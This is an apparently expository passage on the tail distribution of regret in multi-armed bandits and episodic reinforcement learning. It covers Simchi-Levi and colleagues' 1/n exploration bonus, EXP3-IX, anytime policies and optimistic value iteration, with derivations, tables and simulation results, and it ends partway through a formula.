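Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved that a policy must give up consistency to make the chance of losing a fixed fraction of the run exponentially small, so its expected regret grows like a power of T in at least some fixed environments. They also proved that such a policy can still be worst-case optimal. They designed a policy whose worst-case expected regret is of order √(T ln T) and whose chance of such a loss falls at least as fast as exp(−c√T), for some constant c > 0.

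### Consistency rules out a light tail

Suppose arm A has a mean of 0.5 and arm B a mean of 0, with normal noise of variance σ². For any β > 0, a consistent policy pulls B fewer than T^β times in nearly every long run. Now raise B's mean to 1, so that B is the better arm. A run in which B gets so few pulls, with an average near 0, now loses 0.5 at almost every step. Each pull of B contributes evidence of 1/(2σ²), so a change of measure gives such runs a probability of at least about

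exp(−T^β / (2σ²)).

This holds for every β above 0, so the probability cannot fall as fast as exp(−T^c) for any c > 0.

If the policy has logarithmic regret in every environment, B gets only about C ln T pulls for some constant C. The bound then becomes T^(−C/(2σ²)), a power law. This applies to UCB, successive elimination and Thompson sampling. R-UCB with f(t) = ln t pulls a worse arm about (ln T)² times, so its bound is exp(−c(ln T)²), which is smaller than any power of 1/T, but the tail is still heavy.

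The new result covers every consistent policy but, unlike Fan and Glynn's theorem for optimized algorithms, does not give a tail exponent. It is a modest step from their work, because they had already shown that keeping the probability of large regret at exp(−T^β) in every environment requires pulling each worse arm on the order of T^β times.

### A bonus that starts high and falls fast

The new policy is ordinary successive elimination or UCB with one change. The standard bonus is σ√(η ln T / n), and Simchi-Levi and colleagues replace it with

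σ√(η T ln T) / n.

The new bonus is √(T/n) times the standard one. The table compares them for T = 10,000, η = 4 and σ = 1.

| Pulls of the arm, n | Standard bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 607 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

Successive elimination drops an arm when its average falls more than two bonuses below another's. For a gap of 0.5, this takes about 590 pulls of each arm with the standard bonus and about 2,430 with the new one.

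The new bonus is W/n, where W = σ√(ηT ln T), which is 607 here. Two arms still in play have each been pulled n times, so multiplying their averages by n gives their total rewards. The policy therefore drops an arm once its total is more than 2W behind the other's, and this threshold stays the same throughout the run.

On average, the worse arm's total falls behind by Δ each time the policy pulls both arms. The regret by the time the policy drops that arm is therefore about 2W, or 1,214, unless the gap is too small for the totals to separate that far before the run ends, in which case the regret is lower. With the standard bonus, the regret is about 295 at a gap of 0.5 and 147 at a gap of 1. A policy with the new bonus has regret of order √(T ln T) even when the arms are easy to tell apart, so it is not consistent.

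### Keeping a worse arm or dropping the best one

Successive elimination with two arms can incur a large regret x either by keeping the worse arm too long or by dropping the better arm.

Suppose it keeps B, the worse arm, until the regret reaches x. By then A's total should be ahead by x, but it is still ahead by less than 2W, so noise must have reduced the lead by at least x − 2W. Each arm has had at most T/2 pulls, so the noise in the difference between the totals has a variance of at most σ²T. When x exceeds 2W, the chance of this is therefore at most

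exp(−(x − 2W)² / (2σ²T)).

If x is proportional to T, this is exponentially small in T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that the standard bonus would be enough for this part of the proof.

To drop A by mistake, the policy must see B's total get 2W ahead, although on average it falls behind. After n pulls of each arm, the chance of this is at most

exp(−(nΔ + 2W)² / (4σ²n)).

Since (a + b)² ≥ 4ab, (nΔ + 2W)² is at least 8nΔW. The n cancels, so the chance is at most exp(−2ΔW/σ²) whenever the mistake occurs. Summing over n multiplies this bound by at most T/2. A regret of cT requires a gap Δ of at least c, so 2ΔW/σ² is at least 2cW/σ², which grows like √(T ln T).

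The cancellation depends on the bonus shrinking as 1/n. With the standard bonus, the lead B needs is 2σ√(ηn ln T), which is small when n is small. At n = 1 the exponent is about η ln T, and the chance of dropping the best arm is roughly T^(−η).

The standard bonus with a tiny failure probability δ also gives a light tail, but it leads to much higher regret because it stays large for longer than necessary. At a fixed gap, an average of √T rewards is accurate enough that the chance of ranking the arms in the wrong order is exponentially small in √T. Only about the first √T pulls need extra protection, and the new bonus is concentrated on them.

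At T = 10,000, η = 4 and a gap of 0.5, the bound on the probability of dropping the best arm is about exp(−607) for each n. But with the standard bonus and correctly known noise, that probability is below one in 10¹⁸. At these settings, the new bonus multiplies the regret by four to remove a negligible risk. It is more useful when η is small or the noise is larger than assumed.

UCB with the new bonus stops pulling the worse arm after about W/Δ pulls, so its regret is about W instead of 2W. Its chance of abandoning the best arm has about the same exponent.

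### The guarantee, and why it cannot be much better

For two arms and η of at least 4, Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that successive elimination with the new bonus has worst-case expected regret of order √(T ln T). For any α above 1/2 and up to 1, the probability of a regret above cT^α is at most

exp(−C T^(α − 1/2))

for large T and some constant C > 0, in every environment. For regret proportional to T, the exponent is of order √T.

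They also prove that no worst-case optimal policy can achieve a higher power of T in the exponent. When α = 1, for example, a worst-case optimal policy can pull an arm that is worse by 0.5 only about √T times, up to smaller factors, so it drops the arm on evidence of order √T. If the arm is actually the better one, misleading evidence of that strength has a probability of about exp(−c√T). For smaller α, the proof uses a gap of about T^(α−1) between the arms. The policy can then pull the worse arm only about T^(3/2−α) times, and each pull gives evidence of order T^(2α−2), so the total evidence is of order T^(α−1/2).

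The constants in the upper bound are loose. With two arms, σ = 1 and η = 4, the explicit bound on the chance of losing 2,500 in 10,000 steps is above 1, so it gives no information. For a loss of 250,000 in a million steps, the bound is about 10^(−44).

### More arms

The same bonus works with K arms, but worst-case regret is then of order K√(T ln T), while the best possible order is √(KT). Each worse arm adds about W to the regret, so the total grows in proportion to K. The 2022 conference paper *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning* by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu left open whether the extra factor of √K could be removed.

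A later version of the paper removed it with the bonus

σ√(ln T / n) × max(√(η₁T/(nK)), √η₂).

This is the new bonus divided by √K until an arm has had about T/K pulls, and the standard bonus after that. The light tail does not depend on η₂, which can be zero. With ten arms, a million steps, η = 4 and a fixed gap, dividing the bonus by √K cuts UCB's regret from about 67,000 to about 21,000. Worst-case expected regret is now of order √(KT ln T), and the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−cx/√(KT)) for large x. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also adapt the bonus to runs of unknown length.

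The same idea extends to linear bandits, in which each option has d known features and its mean reward is a linear function of them. Here 1/n is replaced by z, a measure of the uncertainty in an option's estimated reward. Standard algorithms use a bonus proportional to √z, and the new one adds a term proportional to z. The tail is again light and regret is still of order √T up to logarithmic factors, though the bound is larger than the standard one by a factor of √d ln T. The policy must maximize a convex function at every step, which can be intractable when there are too many options to list.

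### Wrong values for η and σ

The threshold W depends on η and σ only through σ√η, so assuming too little noise has the same effect as choosing a small η. With the standard bonus, either one changes how fast regret grows. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that with means of 1 and 0, expected regret is at least about T^(1−η) for successive elimination and T^(1−2η) for UCB. Both bounds are close to T when η is small.

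With the new bonus, a smaller η changes only the constants in the regret bound. Wrongly dropping the best arm adds at most ΔT to the regret and has a probability of about exp(−2ΔW/σ²), where σ is the true noise level. The expected regret from this error is therefore at most about ΔT·exp(−2ΔW/σ²), which peaks at σ²T/(2eW) when the gap Δ is σ²/(2W). Because W grows like √(T ln T), this peak is at most of order √T for any fixed η. The worst-case regret bound is proportional to √(max(η, 1/η)) and holds for every η above zero.

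Suppose a user with 10,000 steps and a gap of 0.5 assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 when it is really 1. With the standard bonus and η = 4, successive elimination drops the best arm after a single pull of each arm in 11 per cent of runs. With the new bonus, assuming 0.1 instead of 1 lowers W to 61 and typical regret from 1,214 to about 121, and the chance of ever dropping the best arm is still below 10^(−26). The user does better than with the correct standard deviation, which suggests that η = 4 is larger than necessary.

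A fairer comparison therefore uses a smaller η for the new bonus. With η at about 0.24, both bonuses have a regret of 295 at a gap of 0.5, and the new bonus has at most about an exp(−147) chance of dropping the best arm. The standard bonus still has lower regret at larger gaps.

The proof of this robustness requires sub-Gaussian noise, though the size of the noise can be unknown. If rewards can be extremely large, a single one may exceed the threshold. The conference paper lists noise that is not sub-Gaussian as an open problem.

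### Simulations

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the policies on two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 500 steps. They set κ = σ√η to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and ran each policy 5,000 times at each value. For Thompson sampling, κ was the standard deviation the algorithm assumed. Always pulling the better arm gives a total reward of 400 on average.

With the standard bonus, UCB's total reward averaged 350 at κ = 0.1 and 390 at κ = 0.8. With the new bonus, it averaged 393 at κ = 0.1 and 387 at κ = 0.2. The best averages are almost the same, but the distributions differ. Under the standard policies and Thompson sampling, many runs had a total reward near 100, which is what the worse arm yields over 500 steps. An average of 350 would result if about one run in six were stuck on that arm from the start. With the new bonus, almost no runs had totals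 near 100.

The results also agree with the estimate that regret is about W for UCB and 2W for successive elimination. At κ = 0.2, the estimates are 11 and 22, and the measured losses were 12.5 and 23.3.

The second test used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the average total reward.

| Policy | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination, standard bonus | 293 | 312 | 352 | 317 |
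| UCB, standard bonus | 339 | 349 | 360 | 369 |
| Thompson sampling | 341 | 350 | 360 | 365 |
| Successive elimination, new bonus | 362 | 334 | 284 | 252 |
| UCB, new bonus | 371 | 361 | 339 | 310 |

At κ = 0.8, successive elimination with the new bonus did barely better than picking arms at random, which gives a total reward of 250. An arm was eliminated only if its total reward fell 89 behind the leader's, but after 125 pulls of each arm, even the worst arm is only 75 behind on average. These runs used the bonus without the √K correction, which would have halved the threshold.

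The new bonus does better in the experiments partly because κ is small. Even κ = 0.8 gives η = 0.64, while UCB usually uses η = 2 or more. The simulations therefore mainly show that the new bonus performs well when there is too little exploration.

### EXP3-IX

A policy with a light tail and worst-case regret of order √T existed seven years earlier for rewards between 0 and 1. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) studied adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may choose every reward. Regret in this setting is the policy's total loss minus the total loss of the single arm that is best over the whole run, where a loss is 1 minus the reward.

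A standard algorithm for this problem, Exp3, picks arms at random and estimates the losses it does not see. If it picks an arm with probability p and observes a loss ℓ, it records ℓ/p for that arm and 0 for the others. These estimates are right on average but vary widely, because a loss of 1 from an arm picked with probability 0.0001 is recorded as 10,000. Earlier remedies forced the algorithm to pick arms uniformly at random on the order of √(KT) times, which wastes pulls when many arms are poor.

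Neu's algorithm, EXP3-IX, changes the estimate instead:

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. At each step, pick an arm with probability p proportional to its weight, and observe its loss ℓ.
3. Record an estimated loss of ℓ/(p + γ) for that arm and 0 for the others.
4. Multiply the arm's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), and repeat from step 2.

Here η is a learning rate, and γ is a small constant that keeps every estimate from exceeding 1/γ. It also biases the loss estimates slightly downward, especially for arms the algorithm rarely picks, so the algorithm explores those arms a little more. Neu calls this implicit exploration.

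The proof has to rule out the best arm looking much worse than it is, as in successive elimination. Neu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's total estimated loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ). With η = 2γ = √(2 ln K/(KT)), this leads to

regret ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. None of the settings involve δ, so the bound holds for every δ at once and limits the whole tail of one algorithm. The new bonus and EXP3-IX work on the same scale. Both compare the arms' totals, and both need a difference of order √T, up to logarithms and factors of K, before they nearly give up on an arm.

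In the trial of two drugs with a million patients, the bound limits the chance of losing 90,000 cures to about 4 in 10¹⁶. The rough estimate of the chance of losing a whole trial with KL-UCB was 1 in 85 million. But the same bound allows a regret of about 6,700 in half of all trials, while KL-UCB's expected regret is about 68.

EXP3-IX requires a known range for the rewards, but normally distributed noise is unbounded. One could rescale the rewards using limits that they will probably all stay within, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that this makes the regret bound grow like (ln(1/δ))^(3/2) instead of ln(1/δ). The limits would also depend on δ, so the bound would no longer describe the tail of a single policy. Their contribution is therefore a policy whose regret has a light tail even when the noise is unbounded.

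### An open question in the theory of bandits

EXP3-IX has a smaller regret bound if the user chooses δ in advance. For two arms, a million steps and δ = 10^(−6), the bound is about 15,000 for the version tuned to δ and about 38,000 for the version that covers every δ. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) proved that a difference of this kind is unavoidable. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most C√(KT) for every sequence of losses, then for small δ there is a sequence on which its regret exceeds a constant times √(KT) ln(1/δ)/C with probability at least δ/2. Therefore, no single algorithm with this guarantee can replace ln(1/δ) with a lower power for all δ.

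Lattimore and Szepesvári carry this lower bound over to bandits with normal rewards in section 17.1 of their book, and ask whether a policy can match it. They suspect that some policy and some constant B satisfy

P(regret ≥ B√(KT) ln(1/δ)) ≤ δ

for every δ between 0 and 1 and all normal rewards with variance 1 and gaps of at most 1. Such a policy would have expected regret of order √(KT), with no logarithm of T, and a tail that falls exponentially in x/√(KT).

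The policy of Simchi-Levi and colleagues comes close. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most a constant times

√(KT) × (√(ln T) + ln(1/δ)/√(ln T)).

They describe this as a partial answer, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, at a million steps the policy's bound is lower than the conjectured one for very rare losses (δ below about 0.6 per cent) and higher when δ is larger. The remaining problem is to remove the factor √(ln T) from the regret of ordinary runs without making the tail heavy again.

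Later work obtains light tails for a different kind of regret. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) counts a loss only when the chosen arm's mean is below a target set by the user. Its basic algorithm, SELECT, tests a candidate arm against the target and moves on if the arm fails. SELECT's regret can have a heavy tail because its rounds grow exponentially longer and a test can occasionally keep a bad arm for a long time. A modified version, SELECT-LITE, changes both features, and the probability that it keeps testing a bad arm for more than k steps is at most exp(−ck^ζ), for positive constants c and ζ.

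The conflict between consistency and light tails does not arise under this measure. In the example with A at 0.5 and B at either 0 or 1, staying with A incurs no regret if the target is 0.5 or less. If the target is higher, the algorithm can detect from A's rewards that A falls short and keep exploring.

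## The trade-off between average regret and tail risk, and the value of knowing the horizon

Consistent policies have low average regret in every fixed environment but a heavy tail. The policy with the 1/n bonus has a light tail, but its average regret is about √T even when the arms are easy to tell apart. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows how light the tail can be for the many policies between these two, which depends partly on whether the policy knows the horizon.

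### How light the tail can be

Two exponents, α and β, describe a policy's average performance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its worst-case expected regret is of order T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, and its expected regret in each fixed environment is of order T^β. A consistent policy has β = 0, and the policy with the 1/n bonus has α = β = 1/2. We need only consider β ≤ α, because regret in a fixed environment cannot grow faster than regret in the worst case.

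Let E = −ln P(regret > x), so a larger E means a lighter tail. The table gives the largest E, up to constants and logarithms, that a policy with these averages can reach when x is well above its expected regret. The paper's first table lists the same limits for ln P but omits the minus signs.

| | Horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment | T^β | x^β |
| Hardest environment for each T | smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |

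The limits come from a change of measure. Suppose arm A is better than arm B by Δ, and the policy's expected regret is R. By Markov's inequality, it pulls B at most 2R/Δ times in at least half of all runs. Now raise B's mean by 2Δ, so that B is better by Δ. Each pull of B gives evidence of 2Δ²/σ², so runs with this few pulls of B still have a probability of at least about

exp(−4ΔR/σ²),

and they now lose Δ at nearly every step. In a fixed environment Δ is constant and R is of order T^β, so E is at most of order T^β. A policy can therefore raise E only in proportion to the expected regret it accepts.

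For the hardest environment, the proof uses arms that are as similar as possible, because misleading evidence is then more likely. A loss of x in T steps requires a gap Δ of at least x/T. If Δ equals x/T and R is of order T^α, then ΔR is of order x/T^(1−α). The limit for fixed environments also applies, because the hardest environment is at least as bad as any fixed one.

### A million steps

With α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and a million steps, the worst-case expected regret is of order 1,000 and T^β is about 32. The table shows the limits on E for losses of different sizes.

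| Loss x | Fixed, horizon known | Fixed, horizon unknown | Hardest, horizon known | Hardest, horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 32 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 18 | 32 | 18 |
| 500,000 | 32 | 27 | 32 | 27 |

In a fixed environment, a policy that is given the horizon can reduce the chance of losing 10,000 to about exp(−32), or 1 in 50 trillion. A policy that is not given the horizon can reduce it only to about exp(−10), or 1 in 22,000. These figures omit constants that multiply the exponent, so they only illustrate the size of the difference and do not predict the risk in a real trial.

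Knowing the horizon T matters most for medium-sized losses. If the loss x is a fixed share of T, then x^β and T^β differ only by a constant factor, so a policy that doesn't know T can protect almost as well against a loss of T/2.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also say that the difference disappears in the worst case. By their limits, this holds only while x/T^(1−α) is the smaller term in both columns, that is, for x up to T^((1−α)/(1−β)). In this example, this upper limit on x is exactly 10,000, so the difference reappears at a loss of 100,000. It disappears at every x only when α = β.

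The limits also show which average regret a user would have to let rise to get a higher limit. For a loss of 10,000 in the hardest environment, x/T^(1−α) is the smaller term, so raising β does not help. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the limit from 10 to 32, but it also raises worst-case expected regret from about 1,000 to about 4,000. For a loss of 100,000, T^β is the smaller term, and raising β from 1/4 to 1/3 lifts the limit from 32 to 100. Raising β further would have no effect in the hardest environment unless α also increased.

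### A bonus in two parts

Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that policies can reach all these limits, up to constants and logarithms. When the horizon is known, their policy is successive elimination with a bonus equal to the smaller of

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and η₂ √(T^β ln T / n),

where η₁ and η₂ are tuning constants. The next table gives both parts for two arms and a million steps, with α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and both constants set to 1. The last column is the standard bonus √(ln T / n).

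| Pulls of the arm, n | 1/√n part | 1/n part | Bonus used | Standard bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 2,628 | 20.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 26.3 | 2.09 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.209 | 0.263 | 0.209 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 500,000 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The 1/√n part applies at first, and the 1/n part replaces it after a number of pulls of order T^(2α−β), which is about 16,000 with these settings. By then, the policy has usually dropped any arm with a gap above about 0.33.

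The 1/√n part controls the behavior in a fixed environment. At every n it equals the same number of standard errors, about 21 in the table if the noise has variance 1, so the chance that noise exceeds it is equally small, and E is at least of order T^β. It also limits the regret from a worse arm to order T^β ln T / Δ. But used alone, it would allow a worst-case regret of order T^((1+β)/2), or about 5,600 instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithms.

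The 1/n part prevents this by capping the regret from a worse arm at order T^α, however small the gap Δ. While the 1/n part applies, E is of order ΔT^α, by the same cancellation as in the case α = β = 1/2. The smallest gap that allows a loss of x is Δ = x/T, which makes E of order x/T^(1−α).

With both constants set to 1 and a gap of 0.5, the policy's regret is about 3,500, compared with about 110 for successive elimination with the standard bonus in the table. But the constants can be much smaller. With η₂ = 0.27, the regret is about 250, and for each n the chance of dropping the best arm is at most about exp(−32). The corresponding bound with the standard bonus is one in a million.

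For a single horizon, the 1/√n part is the standard bonus with a larger constant, here √(2.3 ln T / n). The two differ in how the protection grows with the horizon. At a billion steps, E for a mistaken elimination would be about 48 if that constant stayed fixed and about 269 if it grew with T^β.

When β > 0, a wrong guess about the noise changes only the constants, as with the 1/n bonus alone. When β = 0, η₂ must again be large enough for the noise.

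### Why a policy needs the horizon to protect a fixed environment

With a fixed gap, a large loss can happen early. If the gap is 0.5, a policy that spends half of its first 40,000 steps on the worse arm has already lost 10,000, and regret never goes down. A policy that doesn't know the horizon must also have low expected regret at step 40,000, in case the run ends there. It can therefore explore only as much as a run of 40,000 steps allows, even if the run goes on to a million.

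In general, a policy can lose x by step 2x/Δ. Applying the change of measure at that step instead of at T replaces T^β with x^β. In the hardest environment the gap is about x/T, so losing x takes most of the run. By then the policy has had nearly T steps to explore, so a policy designed without knowledge of T does almost as well as one designed for a known T.

The waiting time of UCB leads to the same result. Suppose the bonus is η₂√(t^β/n), and n pulls leave the best arm's average a distance a below the second arm's mean. UCB returns to the best arm once t^β exceeds na²/η₂². The chance of such a bad start is at most exp(−na²/(2σ²)), so a wait of t steps has a chance of at most about

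exp(−η₂² t^β / (2σ²)).

If the bonus contains T^β instead of t^β, it is large enough from the first step. UCB then goes unusually long without pulling the best arm only if na²/η₂² exceeds T^β, so the probability of any unusual loss, medium or large, is about exp(−η₂² T^β / (2σ²)).

Ordinary UCB shows the same effect. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and a first reward of −3 from the better arm, A, UCB with the bonus √(2 ln t / n) did not pull A again until step 189. With the bonus √(2 ln T / n) and a horizon T of a million steps, it pulls A again at step 8. The chance that a bad first reward from A makes UCB pull B a thousand times before returning to A is about 1 in 48,000 with ln t and about 1 in 90 million with ln T. But the chance that UCB never returns to A during the run is about 1 in 230 million with either bonus.

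The version with ln T has to explore early. At step 1,000 it has pulled B roughly twice as often as the version with ln t, so it would be a poor choice if the run might stop there. By the end of the run, the typical number of wrong pulls is about the same for both versions.

### Logarithmic regret without the horizon

Salomon and Audibert had found this difference for policies with logarithmic regret in 2011. They studied how quickly the probability that regret exceeds a fixed multiple of ln T can fall as T grows. UCB with ln T in its bonus, which they call UCB-H, can make this probability fall as fast as any chosen power of 1/T if the multiple is large enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that no anytime policy can make this probability fall faster than every power of 1/ln T. Variants of ordinary UCB already achieve a decrease as fast as any given power of 1/ln T, so estimating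 the variance or the gap cannot fundamentally improve on them.

The result holds even when the policy is designed with almost complete knowledge of the problem. In one example, arm B always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and 0 otherwise. The designer knows that these are the only two possibilities.

1. If A's probability is 1/4, then B is the better arm. A good anytime policy pulls A only about ln N times in the first N steps.
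2. Choose N as a large multiple of ln T. The policy then pulls A only about ln ln T times in those steps.
3. If A's probability is actually 3/4, so few rewards can still look like those of the worse version, with a chance of about exp(−c ln ln T), which is (ln T)^(−c) for some constant c.
4. In those runs, the policy gives nearly all of the first N pulls to B, which is already more than the chosen multiple of ln T.

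For a million steps, ln T is about 14 and ln ln T is about 2.6, so a few unlucky rewards are enough. A policy given T in advance can test A about ln T times before relying on B. But Salomon and Audibert proved that even when the horizon is known, the chance of more than order ln T wrong pulls cannot fall faster than every power of 1/T.

The obstacle for anytime policies disappears if the policy knows the best arm's mean μ*, though not which arm has it. Salomon and Audibert's policy for this case, GCL*, gives each arm the score

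n × (μ* − average)²,

or 0 if the arm's average is above μ*, and pulls the arm with the lowest score. The score measures the evidence that an arm is not the best one. In the trial of two drugs, suppose the doctors know that the better drug cures 60 per cent of patients. After 20 failures in a row, drug A's score is 7.2. Drug B cures 50 per cent, so its score rises by about 0.01 per patient, and the doctors try drug A again after roughly 720 patients on drug B. KL-UCB would wait for about a million. GCL* is an anytime policy, yet its chance of regret above a suitable multiple of ln T falls as fast as any chosen power of 1/T.

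### Anytime policies that work, and one that does not

For runs of unknown length, Simchi-Levi and colleagues use UCB with the smaller of

η₁ (t/K)^α / n and η₂ √(t^β / n)

as the bonus at step t. For β above 0, it has the same average rates as the policy with the known horizon and reaches the limits for anytime policies. These are statements about very long runs. With β = 1/4 and η₂ = 1, the 1/√n part does not overtake the ordinary bonus √(2 ln t / n) until almost half a million steps. The explicit bound on the tail also contains a factor of T³. For two arms with a gap of 0.5 and noise of variance 1, it is therefore above 1 for every possible loss at a million steps, and says nothing about the risk.

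Successive elimination does not work without the horizon. Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2022) explain that a bonus based on the current round t is still small early in the run, so a few bad rewards can eliminate the best arm. UCB would eventually return to that arm, but successive elimination never does.

For example, suppose successive elimination used their anytime bonus for α = β = 1/2, with η = 4, on two normal arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5. In about 1 run in 8,700, it would drop the better arm after pulling each arm once. This chance does not depend on T, so expected regret would grow in proportion to T, as it does for a greedy learner.

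### Shifting baselines and linear rewards

Simchi-Levi and colleagues extend the trade-off to rewards with a baseline that changes over time but is the same for every arm. For example, patients might recover more often in summer whichever drug they take. The baseline cancels out of the regret, but it can distort the comparison between arms. If a policy gives drug A at every odd step and drug B at every even step, and the baseline is higher at odd steps, drug A looks better than it is.

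Their solution is to pull the remaining arms in a fresh random order in each round of successive elimination. The baseline then acts like extra noise in the difference between two arms. If it varies between 0 and M, the tail bounds are the same as before with σ + M/2 in place of σ. Because the method relies on successive elimination, it must know the horizon in advance. It is an open question how to add the same protection to UCB for an anytime policy.

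In linear bandits, z again replaces 1/n as the measure of uncertainty about an option with d features. The bonus is the smaller of η₁(t/d)^α z and η₂√(T^β z), plus a term √(dz) that forces exploration at the start. An anytime version uses t^β instead of T^β. The bounds on the tail probability have the same powers of T and x, with extra factors of d and logarithms. Expected regret is of order d²T^β/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best options at any step.

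In the paper, worst-case expected regret grows like T^(1−α). This must be a misprint for T^α, because T^(1−α) grows more slowly than √T when α is above 1/2, and no policy can achieve that. The tail bound contains the factor (T/d)^(2d+1), which is about 10^105 for d = 10 features and T = 10^6 steps, so the bound is informative only for much longer runs.

### Between logarithmic and power-law regret

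Both ln T and (ln T)² have β = 0, so describing regret by a power of T doesn't distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues study this range with a policy that uses a schedule g(t) growing faster than ln t. If any arm has been pulled fewer than g(t) times, the policy pulls the least-pulled arm. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest index, which in the simplest version is the arm's average reward.

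For suitable schedules, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the environment. The chance that regret exceeds this level by x times the sum of the gaps is at most about exp(−c g(x)), so this bound again depends on x instead of T.

They also determined the constant for losses proportional to T, which the power-law results leave open. With two normal arms of equal variance, and a slowly growing schedule such as (ln t)², E is approximately

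g(T) Δ² / (2σ²).

This is the evidence needed for about g(T) rewards from the best arm to average as low as the second arm's mean. Up to lower-order terms, no policy that meets the same limit on expected regret for all such pairs of arms can have a larger E.

With g(t) = (ln t)² and a million steps, the policy forces about 191 pulls of each arm. At a gap of 0.5 and variance 1, E is about 24, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 24 billion. At a gap of 0.1, E falls to about 1, because the policy forces the same number of pulls whatever the gap. By contrast, the two-part bonus makes an algorithm keep pulling a worse arm for longer when the gap is small, so its protection does not weaken in this way until the 1/n part dominates.

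## Regret tails in reinforcement learning with states

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state as well as the reward, whereas in a bandit problem it affects only the reward. In the episodic setting, the algorithm goes through N episodes of H steps each. At every step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, a doctor might see each of N patients on H visits, with the patient's condition as the state and the treatment as the action.

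A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step. The regret of an episode is the average total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the algorithm followed. The regret R of a run is the sum of the regrets of its N episodes, so N corresponds to the horizon T.

### A bandit problem in two steps

The trial of two drugs fits this description if each patient is an episode of two steps. At the first step, the algorithm gives drug A or drug B, and the patient moves to the state "cured" with probability 0.6 for A or 0.5 for B, and otherwise to "not cured". At the second step, the reward is 1 if the patient is cured and 0 if not, whatever the algorithm does. Each choice of drug B lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so the regret is the same as in the bandit problem. An algorithm that can handle every two-step problem of this form is therefore a bandit algorithm for cure-or-failure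 rewards, and the limits on bandit algorithms apply to it.

The following consequence for the tail is a derivation from the bandit results, not a published theorem about reinforcement learning. Suppose an algorithm has logarithmic expected regret in every such problem. If drug A cured only 40 per cent of patients, the algorithm would give it to at most 2C ln N of them in at least half of all runs, for some constant C. The same change of measure as for bandits, with a factor of at least 2/3 for each patient on A, gives these runs a probability in the original problem of at least

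½ × (2/3)^(2C ln N) = ½ × N^(−0.81C),

and they lose 0.1 on almost every patient. This is a power law, so the regret is heavy-tailed. The same steps show that no algorithm that is consistent in all two-step problems can have a light tail, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved for bandits.

If the algorithm is also optimized for these problems, Fan and Glynn's formula limits its tail exponent to 1.32 for the two drugs, or 1.74 for cure rates of 70 and 50 per cent. Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore far more than an optimized bandit algorithm, so their exponents can be higher.

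Extending impossibility results from bandits in this way is an established method. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) did it for a different pair of guarantees in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, and *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) uses a two-state problem to prove a lower bound on regret.

### Optimistic value iteration with a larger bonus

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe are the first bounds on the whole regret tail in episodic problems. Their main algorithm is a version of UCBVI, which comes from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but has to learn the transition probabilities. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and in every episode it does the following:

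1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.
2. Work backwards from the last step. Value each action at its reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus a bonus. Value each state at its best action.
3. Follow the highest-valued actions for one episode and update the counts.

For an action that the algorithm has tried n times in a given state at step h (counting from 0), the bonus is

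(H − h − 1) × √((½ S ln 2 + μN^α) / n),

where S is the number of states, and μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are tuning constants. The factor H − h − 1 is the most reward that the remaining steps can bring. The original UCBVI has a logarithm of N in place of N^α. This α is unrelated to the α of the bandit trade-off, which described worst-case regret. It corresponds to the bandit β, because it sets how fast expected regret grows in a fixed environment. In the two-step drug problem, the algorithm is simply UCB with a bonus proportional to √(N^α / n), up to a small constant.

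The proof relies on a good event, in which every estimated set of transition probabilities stays close to the true one throughout the run. The bonus is then large enough to cover any error in the estimates, so the value of the best action never comes out too low. Underrating the best arm was the cause of nearly all very large losses in bandits, and the good event excludes it. For one state, action and step, the chance that n observations violate the limit is at most

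2^S × exp(−S ln 2 − 2μN^α) = exp(−2μN^α).

The term ½ S ln 2 in the bonus cancels the factor 2^S. With M actions, the good event therefore fails with probability at most SMHN exp(−2μN^α).

On the good event, the algorithm takes a worse action only while the bonuses along its path are large compared with Δ, which here means the smallest positive gap between the best action and another one in any state. These mistakes add at most

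R₀ = 128 H³SM (½ S ln 2 + μN^α) / Δ

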